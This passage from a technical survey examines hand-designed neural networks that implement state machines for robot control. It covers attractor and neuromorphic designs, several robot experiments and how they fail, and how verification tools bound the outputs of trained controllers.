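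The gap also appeared in a simulation of a ten-state network, where two cells became active together and a third later joined them, although the graph contains no such combined states. In another run, changing the weight between unconnected cells from 0 to −0.3 suppressed this. For the robot, such inhibition could prevent Work and Stop from being active together when "go" and "person" arrive at once. But the stronger signal would then determine the state, and it may not be "person", so the designer would still need the priority rule from the threshold network.

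### Groups of neurons that compete

Neurons in the cortex usually fire far below their maximum rate, so a realistic model can't rely on an output curve that flattens at the top to keep activity stable. Rutishauser and Douglas (2008), in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks*, obtain stable states from competition instead. In their basic circuit, several excitatory neurons share one inhibitory neuron. Each excitatory neuron excites both itself and the inhibitory neuron, which suppresses all the excitatory neurons, so the most active one wins.

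Activity in a single circuit fades when the input stops. Rutishauser and Douglas therefore use two circuits and weakly connect the neurons that represent the same state in each, so that these neurons keep each other active. Transition neurons serve the same function as the AND units in the threshold network, but they only give the next state an advantage in the competition.

With the weights in their example, the winning neuron settles at a level of 5 however strong the original input was. This restores the signal after every symbol, so errors don't accumulate over long inputs. They tested randomly generated machines of up to 40 states on 100 random strings each and found no errors. When they added noise to one four-state machine, it tolerated about 8 percent in the neurons' outputs or about 10 percent in the weights. Above that, its accuracy quickly fell to the 25 percent expected by chance.

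The noise in these tests kept changing, so it partly averaged out over time, but manufacturing errors are constant and do not average out. According to Rutishauser and Douglas's formula for the winner's level, the activity cannot settle at any level if every self-excitation weight is permanently increased by 16 percent. They therefore advise choosing weights in the middle of the permitted ranges.

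Liang and Indiveri, in *Robust State-Dependent Computation in Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, put a related design, the Neural State Machine, on a chip with about 1,000 analogue neurons. A group of eight neurons represents each state. Liang and Indiveri derive inequalities that the connection strengths must satisfy. For example, a group's self-excitation must be greater than 1, or its activity dies out, but less than 1 plus the strength of the inhibitory loop, or its activity keeps growing. The group's firing rate must also stay above a threshold, because below it the group falls silent and the network loses its state. The designer can widen the gap between this threshold and the normal firing rate to leave more room for fluctuations.

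Earlier networks of this type triggered a transition when the combined activity of a state and an input passed a threshold, which worked only if both stayed within narrow ranges. In the Neural State Machine, state activity drives inhibitory neurons that suppress every transition, and the current state lifts the suppression from its own transitions. An input can therefore trigger a transition only if the table has an entry for that input in the current state. Inhibitory inputs can also block a transition, so a designer could let "person" block the one that "go" triggers.

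Liang and Indiveri tested a machine with 8 states and 128 transitions. They triggered 10,000 transitions in random order, and all succeeded. The best-known earlier design completed 97.4 percent of transitions from a state back to itself and 95.4 percent of ordinary transitions between states. It completed 89.0 percent when the same input could trigger several transitions in a row, which required the network to distinguish one long input from two short ones.

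That is a clear improvement, but it's weak evidence of the reliability a safety function needs. Zero failures in 10,000 trials is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At one input every half second, that rate would mean about 17 failures in an eight-hour shift. Also, 97 of the 128 transitions led back to the same state. If the random order included all transitions equally often, about three quarters of the trials required no change of state.

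Another problem with this design is that "go" can activate Work if noise silences every state group, because only the active state suppresses transitions in Liang and Indiveri's equations. The threshold network fails more safely, because without an active state its motor stays off until someone restarts the controller.

### States spread over thousands of neurons

The designs above store a state in one cell or a few. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2022) instead spreads each state over the whole network, representing it as a random list of +1s and −1s with one value per neuron. The similarity of two lists is the average product of their corresponding values. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for independent ones, typically within about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in a network of 10,000 neurons.

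One term in the weights keeps a state stable. For a state with the list *x*, the designer adds *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*N* to the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, where *N* is the number of neurons. This is the rule of the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory. When the network is in state *x*, neuron *i* receives the sum of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ⱼ/*N* over all *j*. Since *x*ⱼ*x*ⱼ is always 1, the sum is *x*ᵢ. Each neuron takes the sign of its sum, so the pattern reproduces itself. If fewer than half of the neurons have the wrong value, each sum still has the correct sign, and the network returns to *x*.

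The other stored patterns interfere with this. Each adds an error to neuron *i* with a random sign and a size equal to the pattern's similarity with *x*, typically about 1/√*N*. With *P* patterns, there are *P* − 1 of these errors. They are independent and partly cancel. Their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of √((*P* − 1)/*N*), or roughly √(*P*/*N*). For 100 patterns in 10,000 neurons, this is about 0.1. The signal is 1, so a neuron gets the wrong sign only if the interference reaches ten standard deviations against the signal, which practically never happens.

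Quadrupling the number of patterns only doubles the interference, to 0.2. With 1,000 patterns it reaches 0.32, and about 8 of the 10,000 neurons would have the wrong sign after one update. Recall worsens gradually until there are around 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 1,400 patterns here. At that point, a Hopfield network's errors reinforce each other and it can no longer recall any of its patterns.

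A second term in the weights drives each transition. Every symbol also has a random list *s*, and while the symbol is present it silences the neurons for which *s* is −1, about half the network. For a transition from *x* to *y*, the designer adds (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)*x*ⱼ*s*ⱼ/*N* to the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, for every neuron *i* that the symbol leaves active. In state *x*, this term gives neuron *i* an input of (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) times the sum of *s*ⱼ/*N* over the active neurons.

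Without the symbol, all neurons are active, the plus and minus ones in *s* nearly cancel, and the term has almost no effect. When the symbol arrives, only neurons with *s*ⱼ = +1 stay active, so the sum is about one half and the term contributes (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)/2. Because half the neurons are inactive, the stabilising term contributes only *x*ᵢ/2. The two terms add up to *y*ᵢ/2, so the neurons take on the pattern of the next state. If the current state has no transition for the symbol, nothing cancels the stabilising term and the network stays in that state.

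Silencing neurons tolerates delays in the input better than a simpler scheme in which the symbol reverses their signs. Reversal works only if the whole input arrives at once. When Cotteret and colleagues spread the input over five time steps, the network corrected each small change before the next one came and never left its state. With silencing, the network still worked when delays were as long as 20 steps.

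A long input causes a different problem if two successive transitions have the same symbol, because the network can make both transitions instead of one. The test machine represented a family tree of Greek gods with 8 states and 16 transitions. When the input "father is" lasted too long, a simple version of the network went past Kronos to his father, Uranus. The full construction prevents this by adding an intermediate pattern to every transition and splitting each symbol into two parts that arrive one after the other. The robot did not need this because none of its symbols causes two changes in a row.

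With the intermediate patterns, each arrow adds three times as much interference as a state, and the total is √((states + 3 × arrows)/*N*). This is about 0.07 for the family tree and 0.04 for the robot's three states and five arrows. If a fault reversed 3,000 of the robot's 10,000 neurons, their pattern would have a similarity of 0.4 with the correct one, more than nine times the interference, so the next update would repair nearly all the damage. In ordinary code, a single flipped bit can turn the number for Stop into the number for Work. A programmer can prevent that by storing three copies and taking a majority vote, so the network's only advantage is that its protection is built into the design.

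The designer can add a transition later without recalculating the old weights. But every addition increases interference for all existing states, so tests of the smaller machine don't fully cover the larger one.

Cotteret and colleagues also measured how large a machine fits. In simulations of random machines, the limit was

states + 2.2 × arrows = 0.10 *N*.

With equal numbers of states and arrows, 10,000 neurons could hold a machine of about 290 states. However, about half of the trials at this limit failed, even though each consisted of only six transitions, so a safety controller would have to stay far below it. It is hard to say how far, because the researchers tried each combination of sizes at most once, too few trials to measure small failure rates. Patterns with only a few active neurons are more efficient, and their capacity grew roughly as *N*^1.9, so twice as many neurons could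 hold a machine almost four times as large.

### Damaged weights and physical chips

To imitate poor hardware, Cotteret and colleagues kept only the sign of each weight in the family-tree network, so that every weight was +1 or −1, and then added fixed random errors. The network followed the same sequence of states even when the errors had a standard deviation of 2, which made them larger than the weights. At a standard deviation of 5 it still made the right transitions, but its patterns were no longer perfect, and beyond that it failed. The network also worked with 98 percent of its weights set to zero. In a separate test with undamaged weights, it worked when each neuron had only a 10 percent chance of updating at each step.

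The network tolerates independent errors because each neuron adds up 10,000 inputs. The useful parts of these inputs all push the sum in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while independent errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of that number. In a rough calculation for the family tree, a neuron's sum is 4.8 standard deviations on the correct side of zero at an error level of 2. At a level of 5 it is 2.1 standard deviations, so about 2 percent of the neurons are wrong at any moment, which fits the imperfect patterns in the simulation. Averaging does not protect against errors that are not independent. For example, if a temperature change shifted all the neurons' thresholds in the same direction, a larger network would be no safer.

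Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed representations enable robust multi-timescale symbolic computation in neuromorphic hardware*, then moved the method to spiking neurons, which send brief pulses instead of constant values. In this version the neurons form blocks of eight, and only one neuron in each block can be active at a time. *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering* accepted the paper in March 2025, according to the University of Groningen's *Paper Accepted into IOPscience Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering* (2025).

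The main test machine has 23 states. It reads a binary number one digit at a time, and its final state is the remainder when that number is divided by 23. A simulation with 2,048 neurons and noisy one-bit weights reached the correct state for every sequence tried. Given 68, for instance, it stopped in state 22. Intel's neuromorphic research chip Loihi 2 ran the same machine with 1,024 neurons and 8-bit weights, also without error in the reported sequences.

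A third experiment used memristors, electronic components that store a weight as an electrical conductance. An array of 4,096 of them held two state machines with four states each, one after the other, while a PC simulated the network's 64 neurons. A row of faulty devices passed almost no current and some others passed far too much, but the network still made the correct transitions, which is good evidence that the method tolerates bad components. The experiment didn't test the interference calculation, because 64 neurons are too few for random patterns and the researchers instead chose patterns by hand that don't overlap.

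In further simulations the capacity grew in proportion to *N*²/(log *N*)², so doubling the network from 2,048 to 4,096 neurons allows a machine about 3.4 times as large. One-bit weights reduced the capacity by a factor of about four. Overlapping patterns also save neurons. On Loihi 2 each state has 128 active neurons, so without overlap the network's 1,024 neurons could represent only eight states.

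These results support the reply to the "ordinary code" objection for imprecise hardware. Trained networks for analogue chips usually need further training or adjustment on the chip itself. Cotteret and colleagues calculated the weights directly and didn't have to tune them for any of the three systems, although they had to program a special type of neuron on Loihi 2.

Neither they nor Liang and Indiveri compare their chip's energy use with that of a small conventional processor running the same table. Such a processor can run the 23-state machine with one line of arithmetic that doubles the state, adds the new digit, and takes the remainder after division by 23. The neuromorphic chips could plausibly use less power, especially if the sensors and other networks already use neuromorphic hardware, but someone would have to measure it.

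None of these experiments connected a network to a motor, so they did not test whether a single network can handle both decisions and movement. *From bricks to blueprints* (2025), a post from CogniGron, a research centre at the University of Groningen, describes combining neuromorphic components for larger tasks as a fundamental open challenge.

### From an exact guarantee to a conditional one

A continuous network has no steps, so the requirement "after 'person', the motor is off at the next step" must be restated in terms of time, for example "if the 'person' signal lasts at least 50 milliseconds, the motor is off within 100 milliseconds". The state machine's table gives neither number. Cotteret and colleagues' spiking network ignores inputs that are too short, and the minimum length depends on how quickly its synapses respond.

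The same network also passes through patterns that aren't in the table. To make the timing of inputs less critical, its designers gave each state a second "bridge" pattern. An input takes the network to the bridge pattern of the next state, and the network completes the transition only when the input ends. So if a person stands in front of the robot, the network stays in the bridge pattern for Stop until the person leaves, and only then reaches Stop. This is safe if the motor runs only while the pattern for Work is active. If the motor instead ran until the network reached Stop, the robot would keep driving for as long as the person stood there.

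The guarantee is also probabilistic, as it was for the threshold network with Gaussian noise. If the weights are within their permitted ranges, the inputs last long enough and are neither too weak nor too strong, and the noise stays below a stated level, then the network follows its table with at most a certain probability of failure per hour.

A designer has to test each of these conditions on the particular chip and show that it still holds as the chip warms up and ages. The published inequalities help the designer choose where to start, but they can't replace these measurements. Liang and Indiveri, for example, derive theirs for average firing rates and treat several inhibitory groups as one, while the chip has eight slightly different neurons for each state.

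## Experiments with robots run by hand-designed networks

None of those chips controlled a motor, but a few research groups have connected hand-designed networks to robots, some physical and some simulated. Using a robot adds a new way to fail, because the network can go through the right states in the right order while the robot stays in place. This happened with a small crawling robot at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

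### A crawling robot with twelve neurons

The robot is a flexible lattice of ten plastic blocks with four feet. Four actuators, which are rods that a motor can lengthen or shorten, bend its body. Spaeth, Tebyani and colleagues (2020), in *Spiking neural state machine for gait frequency entrainment*, designed a controller for it from twelve spiking neurons, without any training. The controller follows a state machine with four states that repeat in a fixed order:

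| State | Extends | Contracts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actuator 1 | Actuator 3 | Lifts the left front foot |
| B | Actuator 2 | Actuator 4 | Moves the left front foot forward |
| C | Actuator 3 | Actuator 1 | Lowers the left front foot and lifts the right |
| D | Actuator 4 | Actuator 2 | Moves the right front foot forward |

The front feet have spikes that grip the floor, while the rear feet are smooth and slide, so each cycle should pull the body forward a little.

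Each state has its own latch, a circuit of three neurons that stores one bit. Two of the neurons excite each other so strongly that whenever one fires, the other fires in response, so they keep firing in turn once started. The third neuron inhibits both, and a single spike from it stops them. They then stay silent until an outside signal arrives. An input to the pair therefore sets the latch to 1, and an input to the third neuron resets it to 0.

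The four latches form a ring and represent the current state as a one-hot code. The active latch weakly excites the next one, and this excitation builds up over many spikes until the next latch starts firing. The new latch then triggers the old latch's reset neuron. Spaeth and colleagues took the neurons' properties from published measurements of human cells. That left five connection strengths to choose by hand, which took a little trial and error. A small computer on the robot simulates the neurons.

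A second version of the robot can also crawl backwards. It has another ring of four latches for this and one extra neuron that switches the forward ring off and the backward ring on. The researchers triggered this neuron at an arbitrary moment, without a sensor, and the robot reversed as designed. They point out that a bumper could trigger it instead.

### Correct states and useless movement

The first ring that Spaeth and colleagues built went through A, B, C and D in the correct order, but too quickly, so each actuator had to reverse before it had moved far. In a simulation with idealised actuators, the rods only made short movements back and forth. Friction made this worse on the physical robot, which moved "extremely inefficiently or not at all", though they give no measurement of this.

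They solved the problem with position feedback. Let *z* be the position of the actuator that should be extending, from 0 (fully contracted) to 1 (fully extended), and let *z*\* be the position of the opposite one. The latch for the next state then receives an inhibitory current of

25 picoamperes × ((1 − *z*) + *z*\*).

At the start of a state, *z* is close to 0 and *z*\* is close to 1, so the current is about 50 picoamperes. It falls to zero as the two actuators reach their targets, and the next latch cannot easily switch on until then. With this feedback, the robot crawled at about 3 centimetres a minute in a recording of roughly five minutes. The speed of the actuators was the main limit.

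A model checker that examined only the four-state machine would have passed both versions, because "B always follows A" is true with and without feedback. The state machine doesn't include how long a state lasts or how far an actuator moves, so no property written in terms of its states can distinguish the robot that crawls from the one that twitches. To tell them apart, a designer would need a property like "B begins only after actuator 1 has extended by at least 90 percent", which describes the body as well as the network.

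The feedback also makes the liveness property "every state is eventually followed by the next" depend on working actuators. If an actuator jams, the inhibition remains and the ring stays in the same state. Waiting is probably the better response to a jammed actuator, but a designer should put that choice in the specification.

The simulated snake in *A Neuromorphic Architecture for Scalable Event-Based Control* (Huo, Forni and Sepulchre, 2025) had a related coordination problem. It has five rigid links and four joints, with a muscle on each side of every joint. Two neurons that inhibit each other control each joint. Each neuron fires when the inhibition from the other ends, so the left and right muscles contract in turn. With only these pairs, every joint alternated as designed, but the snake's head followed a different path when the joints started at different points in their cycles.

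Huo and colleagues therefore added two rings of five neurons. The forward ring activates the joints in order from first to fourth, and the backward ring activates them in reverse. The fifth neuron in each ring sets the pause before the next wave. All ten neurons inhibit one another, so only one ring can run at a time. The snake then moved coherently, and a single external pulse could shift all four joints to a new phase together.

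### Behaviour between the states

In both cases the designers could repair the controller by adding connections. Behaviour that has no clear place in the state machine is harder to deal with. Egbert, Jeong and Postlethwaite (2020), in *Where Computation and Dynamics Meet*, studied controllers from an evolutionary search, but restricted the search to controllers that resemble a state machine. Each controller had to contain a heteroclinic network, in which a state is a point that attracts nearby activity from some directions and lets it escape in others. The activity stays near one state for a while and then moves quickly to another.

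The test was a minimal version of categorical perception, in which a robot has to sort what it senses into categories and act accordingly. Egbert and colleagues could describe some of the robot's behaviour as transitions between states. Other behaviour, which they call essential, was a "subtle ongoing interaction" between the controller and its surroundings that cannot be described that way.

The review *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation* (Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite, 2024) describes the same experiment more favourably. It notes that the controllers made discrete decisions about surroundings that kept changing. It also mentions a worm-like crawling robot whose rhythm adapts to its sensors, and concludes that controllers of this type were easier to interpret or design because they resembled a state machine. The two accounts are compatible, and Postlethwaite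 is an author of both. A partial description can help an engineer understand a controller, but a proof based on it covers only the behaviour described. This is a problem for a safety case because Egbert and colleagues' controllers needed the behaviour that the description leaves out to do their task.

This result is only limited evidence against fully hand-designed networks, because evolved networks can come to rely on any interaction with the surroundings that improves the score, while a designer can leave such interactions out. The designer must then find another way to do the task, and the crawling robot suggests that this often means adding continuous feedback, which the table also does not cover.

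Heteroclinic networks have another drawback for a robot like the one that stops for people. Ashwin and colleagues explain that their transitions have no threshold, so the network can leave a state without any input. This is useful for producing a crawling rhythm, but it is dangerous in the Stop state. If a state has two exits, sensory input can make the desired one more likely, but small amounts of noise also affect the choice. For computations that should respond to inputs, Ashwin and colleagues recommend excitable networks, whose transitions have a threshold, although noise can still trigger them occasionally.

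### Moving a controller from simulation to a machine

Designers usually develop a controller in simulation, but many controllers perform worse on a physical robot, a problem known as the reality gap. In *A Bioinspired Synthetic Nervous System Controller for Pick-and-Place Manipulation*, Li, Sukhnandan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a partly hand-designed network developed in simulation could control a physical robot without adjustment. They converted a large 3D printer into a machine that grasps a 20-gram cube, carries it to another place and returns to its starting position.

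The nervous system that controls feeding in a sea slug inspired the layout of their network. Sensory neurons compare positions and forces with thresholds and connect to eight command neurons, one for each subtask, such as grasping or lifting the cube. A command neuron fires if all its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs are. Below the command neurons, four neurons control basic movements: go to the object, go to the target, lift, and open the gripper. Each of these fires if any of its inputs is active. The two layers work like the AND and OR units of the threshold network.

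Sensor readings determine the order of the subtasks. Once the gripper is close to the cube, for example, the sensory neurons activate a different command neuron. The researchers chose which neurons to connect, and supervised training set the connection strengths so that each small subnetwork computed its intended function. A designer can therefore say what every neuron is for, but the trained strengths lack the kind of proof that exists for calculated weights.

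The controller worked on the machine with the same parameters as in simulation, which is encouraging, but the machine made the task easy. Its stepper motors move to a commanded position almost regardless of the forces involved. The controller received the positions of the cube and the target as fixed numbers, and it calculated the gripper's position from the motors on the assumption that they never missed a step. A person pressed a button when the gripper touched the cube, and so performed part of the sensor-to-symbol mapping, which turns physical events into inputs for the state machine.

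A control cycle took 16.5 milliseconds on average in simulation and 85.5 on the physical robot. The network's calculations took only about 6 of those 85.5 milliseconds, and most of the rest went into communication with the motors. Some movements were jerky, because a motor could finish one short move before the next command arrived. To smooth them, Li and colleagues let up to ten move commands wait in a queue.

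The slower cycle and the queue matter little for picking up a cube. For the robot that stops for people, the slower cycle would delay every stop, because a step lasts about five times as long on the machine as in simulation. The queue could be worse, because if a stop command had to wait behind ten earlier moves, the machine would carry out all ten before stopping. A designer would have to let the stop command bypass the queue, and a proof about the network alone wouldn't show that this was necessary.

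### An arm that looks for a socket

The most ambitious network of this kind has about 30,000 neurons and is for a robot arm that has to find one of four sockets and insert a plug. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) wanted to run the vision, memory, movement and state machine together on neuromorphic chips, without ordinary code to coordinate them.

The state machine controls two main activities, searching and approaching. During the search, a field of 6,400 neurons receives the camera image. One patch of activity forms over a socket and suppresses activity everywhere else. A trained classifier identifies the socket. If it is the wrong one, a neuron breaks up the patch, and a second field that stores the location prevents a new patch from forming there. If it is the right one, another neuron ends the search and allows the approach to begin. The position of the patch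 in the image then determines which way the arm moves. When the plug touches the board, the approach ends and a separate trained network inserts the plug by touch.

Eames and colleagues tested the network in three ways. First, they ran every component of the search and approach on two or three Loihi 2 chips, using recorded camera data and no arm. The network found the requested socket and produced the correct direction of movement. The signal that ends the approach never came because there was no plug to make contact.

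Next, an ordinary computer simulated both the network and the arm. In 250 trials, the plug reached the correct socket 68 percent of the time. The trials didn't include inserting the plug.

The final experiment used a physical KUKA arm and a few of the components, again mostly simulated on an ordinary computer. The paper reports that every approach and 70 percent of insertions succeeded, but not how many trials there were. The sockets were simplified and left 2 millimetres of space on each side of the plug. The state machine isn't among the components listed for this test, so the result provides little evidence about it.

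In some of the failed simulation runs, the classifier had identified the right socket, but the patch of activity became unstable during the approach and the arm drifted off the board. Eames and colleagues had considered adding a neuron that would detect a lost target and send the arm back to its starting position, but they judged it unnecessary. The state machine therefore had no transition for this event, and a table of its transitions would have no column for "target lost". Checking that every cell is filled can't catch an omission like this, because the check covers only the inputs that somebody has listed.

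*Toward autonomous event-based sensorimotor control with supervised gait learning and obstacle avoidance* (2025) describes a small four-legged robot with a simpler division of control. A trained network of spiking neurons produces the rhythm for the legs, and a state machine in ordinary software chooses between walking and crawling. In the demonstration, the robot walked towards a low bridge, detected it with a camera, switched to crawling and passed underneath. The state machine and the simulated neurons both run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer.

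### How sensitive the networks are to their parameters

The crawling robot's latch is the only component in these experiments that researchers tested on a large scale. Spaeth and colleagues simulated one million randomly altered latches and checked whether each could still hold both its firing and its silent state. With a 10 percent change, 1.3 percent of latches failed when only one of the two excitatory neurons changed, 2.8 percent when both changed in the same way, and 5.4 percent when they changed independently.

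The "10 percent" is the combined size of the changes to about eleven parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a typical parameter changed by only about 3 percent. The ring also works only if all its latches work. If each of the four failed independently with a probability of 5.4 percent, about 20 percent of rings would contain at least one broken latch. For the version with eight latches that can reverse, the figure would be 36 percent. Spaeth and colleagues don't calculate these rates, and they leave the reliability of the full ring as a question for future work.

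Nearly all the failures involved one particular combination of changes, mostly to the voltages at which the neurons rest and fire. A 5 percent change in this direction was enough to break a latch, while 15 percent in other directions was not. A chip designer could use this result to decide which voltages to control most carefully. Spaeth and colleagues argue that the sensitivity may not matter much because living cells regulate these voltages closely, but a chip would need similar regulation added by its designer. The test matters little for the robot itself, because its neurons are simulated on a computer and don't vary from one copy to the next.

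Random tests of this kind estimate how often a latch fails, whereas the calculation for the threshold network covers every combination of weight errors below 25 percent. A comparable guarantee for the latch would require a proof that it works for every combination of parameters within some range. Spaeth and colleagues calculated how far each parameter can change on its own. The strength of the connection between the two excitatory neurons, for example, can fall by about 20 percent or rise by 58 percent. But these ranges don't apply when several parameters change together.

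Larger networks have been harder to control. Eames and colleagues' network has 104 parameters that affect its behaviour, and they had to adjust almost all of them by trial and error. Thirty-four of these influenced the field that selects a socket. With the wrong settings, no new patch formed after the first had collapsed, or several formed at once, or one spread over the whole field. Huo and colleagues' snake also needed an adjustment for the simulation in which it responds to obstacles. They raised one parameter, which controls how long the muscle neurons fire, from 1.5 to 2.75. They give no reason, but the change suggests that a new function in the top layer can require retuning at the bottom.

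The socket-finding network was even sensitive to how the software placed it on the chips. The compiler, which assigns neurons to the chips' processing cores, doesn't always divide the network in the same way, and this slightly changes the timing of spikes and therefore when patches form. With many of these divisions, the network misclassified the Ethernet socket, and Eames and colleagues chose the successful run they illustrate from among many that failed. Attaching a software probe to measure the network could also change its behaviour.

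If the same program can behave differently each time someone compiles it, a test covers only the compiled version it was run on. A safety engineer would have to freeze that version and repeat the tests after every change, including the removal of measuring probes.

*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nourse and Quinn, 2026), by contrast, uses a digital neuromorphic chip, SpiNNaker2, on which the neuron model produced exactly the same spikes as in simulation. The network is a ring of neurons in which only one is active at a time, with extra neurons that move the activity forwards or backwards at a chosen speed. Nourse and Quinn derive several of the weights from inequalities instead of searching for them. Such a network could set the rhythm of a walking robot, but they haven't yet connected it to one. The chip reads its inputs from a list prepared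 in advance, because its software didn't yet support this type of neuron in a closed loop.

Nourse and Quinn also provide some of the missing evidence on energy. For 150 simulation steps, the chip used less than a millijoule, while a desktop processor used more than 2 joules. Loading the network and reading out the results used more energy on the chip than on the other machines, though that matters less for a robot that runs all day. The desktop processor had to simulate every neuron, so a comparison with a small processor that runs only the table is still missing. Eames and colleagues' chips used 0.88 watts, which their paper mistakenly describes in places as less than a milliwatt.

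### Robots, trials and missing proofs

| Robot | Where the network ran | Reported test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling robot, physical | Computer on the robot | Recordings of crawling and reversing | About 3 cm a minute; reversed on command |
| Pick-and-place machine, physical | PC | Number of trials not given | Moved the cube to its target |
| Socket-finding arm, simulated | Ordinary computer | 250 trials | 68 percent reached the socket |
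| Socket-finding arm, physical, some components only | Mostly an ordinary computer | Number of trials not given | 70 percent of insertions succeeded |
| Snake, simulated | Ordinary computer | Demonstration with two obstacles | Turned at the first, retreated at the second |
| Four-legged robot, physical, state machine in ordinary code | Raspberry Pi | One demonstration | Crawled under the bridge |

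Only two of these physical robots, the crawler and the pick-and-place machine, clearly ran on a state machine made of neurons, and the pick-and-place machine's connection strengths were learned through training. Neither robot used a neuromorphic chip. The paper on the four-legged robot lists two more robots with hand-designed rhythm networks in a table that compares latency, memory and energy, but not how often each robot succeeded. This omission is typical of research that aims to show that something is possible.

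Only the simulated arm experiment had enough trials to give a meaningful success rate. The arm succeeded in 68 percent of its 250 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 74 percent. Even if every trial had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.2 percent, which is far too high for a function that protects people.

None of the tasks was safety-critical. The closest are the crawler's reversal, which no sensor triggered, and the snake's response to obstacles, which begins only after contact. A robot that works among people has to respond before it touches anyone. The snake's controller also switches between turning and retreating only when contact ends, so a snake wedged against a wall would presumably keep trying the same manoeuvre. Huo and colleagues call their work "a first and conceptual step" and leave its use on hardware to future research.

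No study in this group proved a property of the closed loop. For the crawler, part of such a proof would be fairly simple. Suppose that both moving actuators cover at least a fraction *v* of their full range every second. Suppose also that the next latch always switches on within *d* seconds once the quantity (1 − *z*) + *z*\* has fallen below some value *e*. This quantity is at most 2 at the start of a state and falls by at least 2*v* per second, so the next state begins within

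(2 − *e*) / (2*v*) + *d* seconds.

If *v* is 0.1, *e* is 0.2 and *d* is half a second, each state lasts at most 9.5 seconds. An engineer would have to measure these three values on the robot. The formula would then guarantee that the cycle continues as long as the measured values remain valid.

To prove that the robot moves forward, the engineer would also have to assume that the front foot on the ground grips while the rear feet slide. On a slippery floor, the robot might not move at all, even though the proof about the cycle would still hold.

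## What verification tools prove about trained controllers

No proof covered both the crawling robot's body and its network. Other researchers produce such proofs for trained networks by running verification tools on the finished controller. Where this works, nobody has to calculate weights by hand.

Verification tools check a trained network by calculating with whole ranges of inputs at once. The network has no table that a tool could read, and its inputs are usually continuous quantities such as distance and speed, so no tool can try them all.

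### How a tool bounds a network's output

Many trained networks use relu neurons, where relu(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network of this kind is

*y* = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + relu(*x*₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose *y* sets a robot's speed in metres per second, and the specification limits the speed to 1.2.

Bound propagation passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range. The resulting upper bound on *y* is 2, which is too weak to prove the limit.

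The true maximum is 1, because the network outputs the larger of its two inputs. If *x*₁ is larger, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₂ = *x*₁, and otherwise *y* = *x*₂. The interval calculation overestimates the maximum because it treats the neurons as independent. They cannot both reach 1 at once, since the first can do so only if *x*₂ is 0 and the second only if *x*₂ is 1.

Splitting the range of *x*₂ tightens the bound on *y*. When *x*₂ is at most 0.5, the neurons' outputs are at most 1 and 0.5, and when it is at least 0.5, these bounds swap, so *y* is at most 1.5 in both halves. With *n* equal pieces the bound is 1 + 1/*n*, so five pieces are enough to prove the speed limit of 1.2. A limit of 1.01 would take 100 pieces, and no number of pieces proves a limit of exactly 1. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five pieces for each of twelve inputs would make 244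 million combinations.

Better tools use straight lines instead of plain intervals. For *z* between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. The second neuron's output is exactly *x*₂, because *x*₂ is never negative. So

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + *x*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This gives 1.5 without any splitting, because part of *x*₂ cancels. The tool can then split on whether the first neuron is on or off, instead of splitting an input. If the neuron is on, *y* = *x*₁, and if it is off, *y* = *x*₂, so the two cases prove the exact limit of 1. Branch and bound generalizes this method by calculating a bound and splitting further only where the bound is too loose.

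All of these methods are sound, which means that the calculated range contains every output the network can produce. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A loose range can result in no answer, but it can't cause the tool to pass an unsafe network. Each relu neuron can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Usually many neurons are always on or always off over the input range being checked, which removes most of the cases. But the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

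### Networks on their own

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on tasks that each consist of a network, a range of inputs and a property of the output. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

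The difficulty of verifying a network depends at least as much on the range of inputs as on the network's size. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 tasks for the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but those tasks concern changes to the pixels of particular photographs. It settled only 63 percent of 60 other image tasks, 36 of which were chosen because it had taken more than 100 seconds to settle them or had failed to do so within 1,000.

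Some of the image tasks are relevant to the sensor-to-symbol mapping. One set tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves very slightly, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of 100 tasks. For networks that recognise traffic signs, it proved none of the 45 tasks and found counterexamples in 36. A proof of this kind shows only that small changes to one picture don't change its label. It doesn't show that the network recognises every person, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are a person.

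Controllers with a few meaningful inputs are much easier to verify. The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, some tasks took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The largest vehicle-steering network whose size Ladner and colleagues list has about 203,000 parameters. It uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Since nobody can specify all possible camera images, the benchmark's designers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its angle and two numbers representing other variation. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 tasks. The results apply to the real aircraft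 only if the generated images resemble those from its camera.

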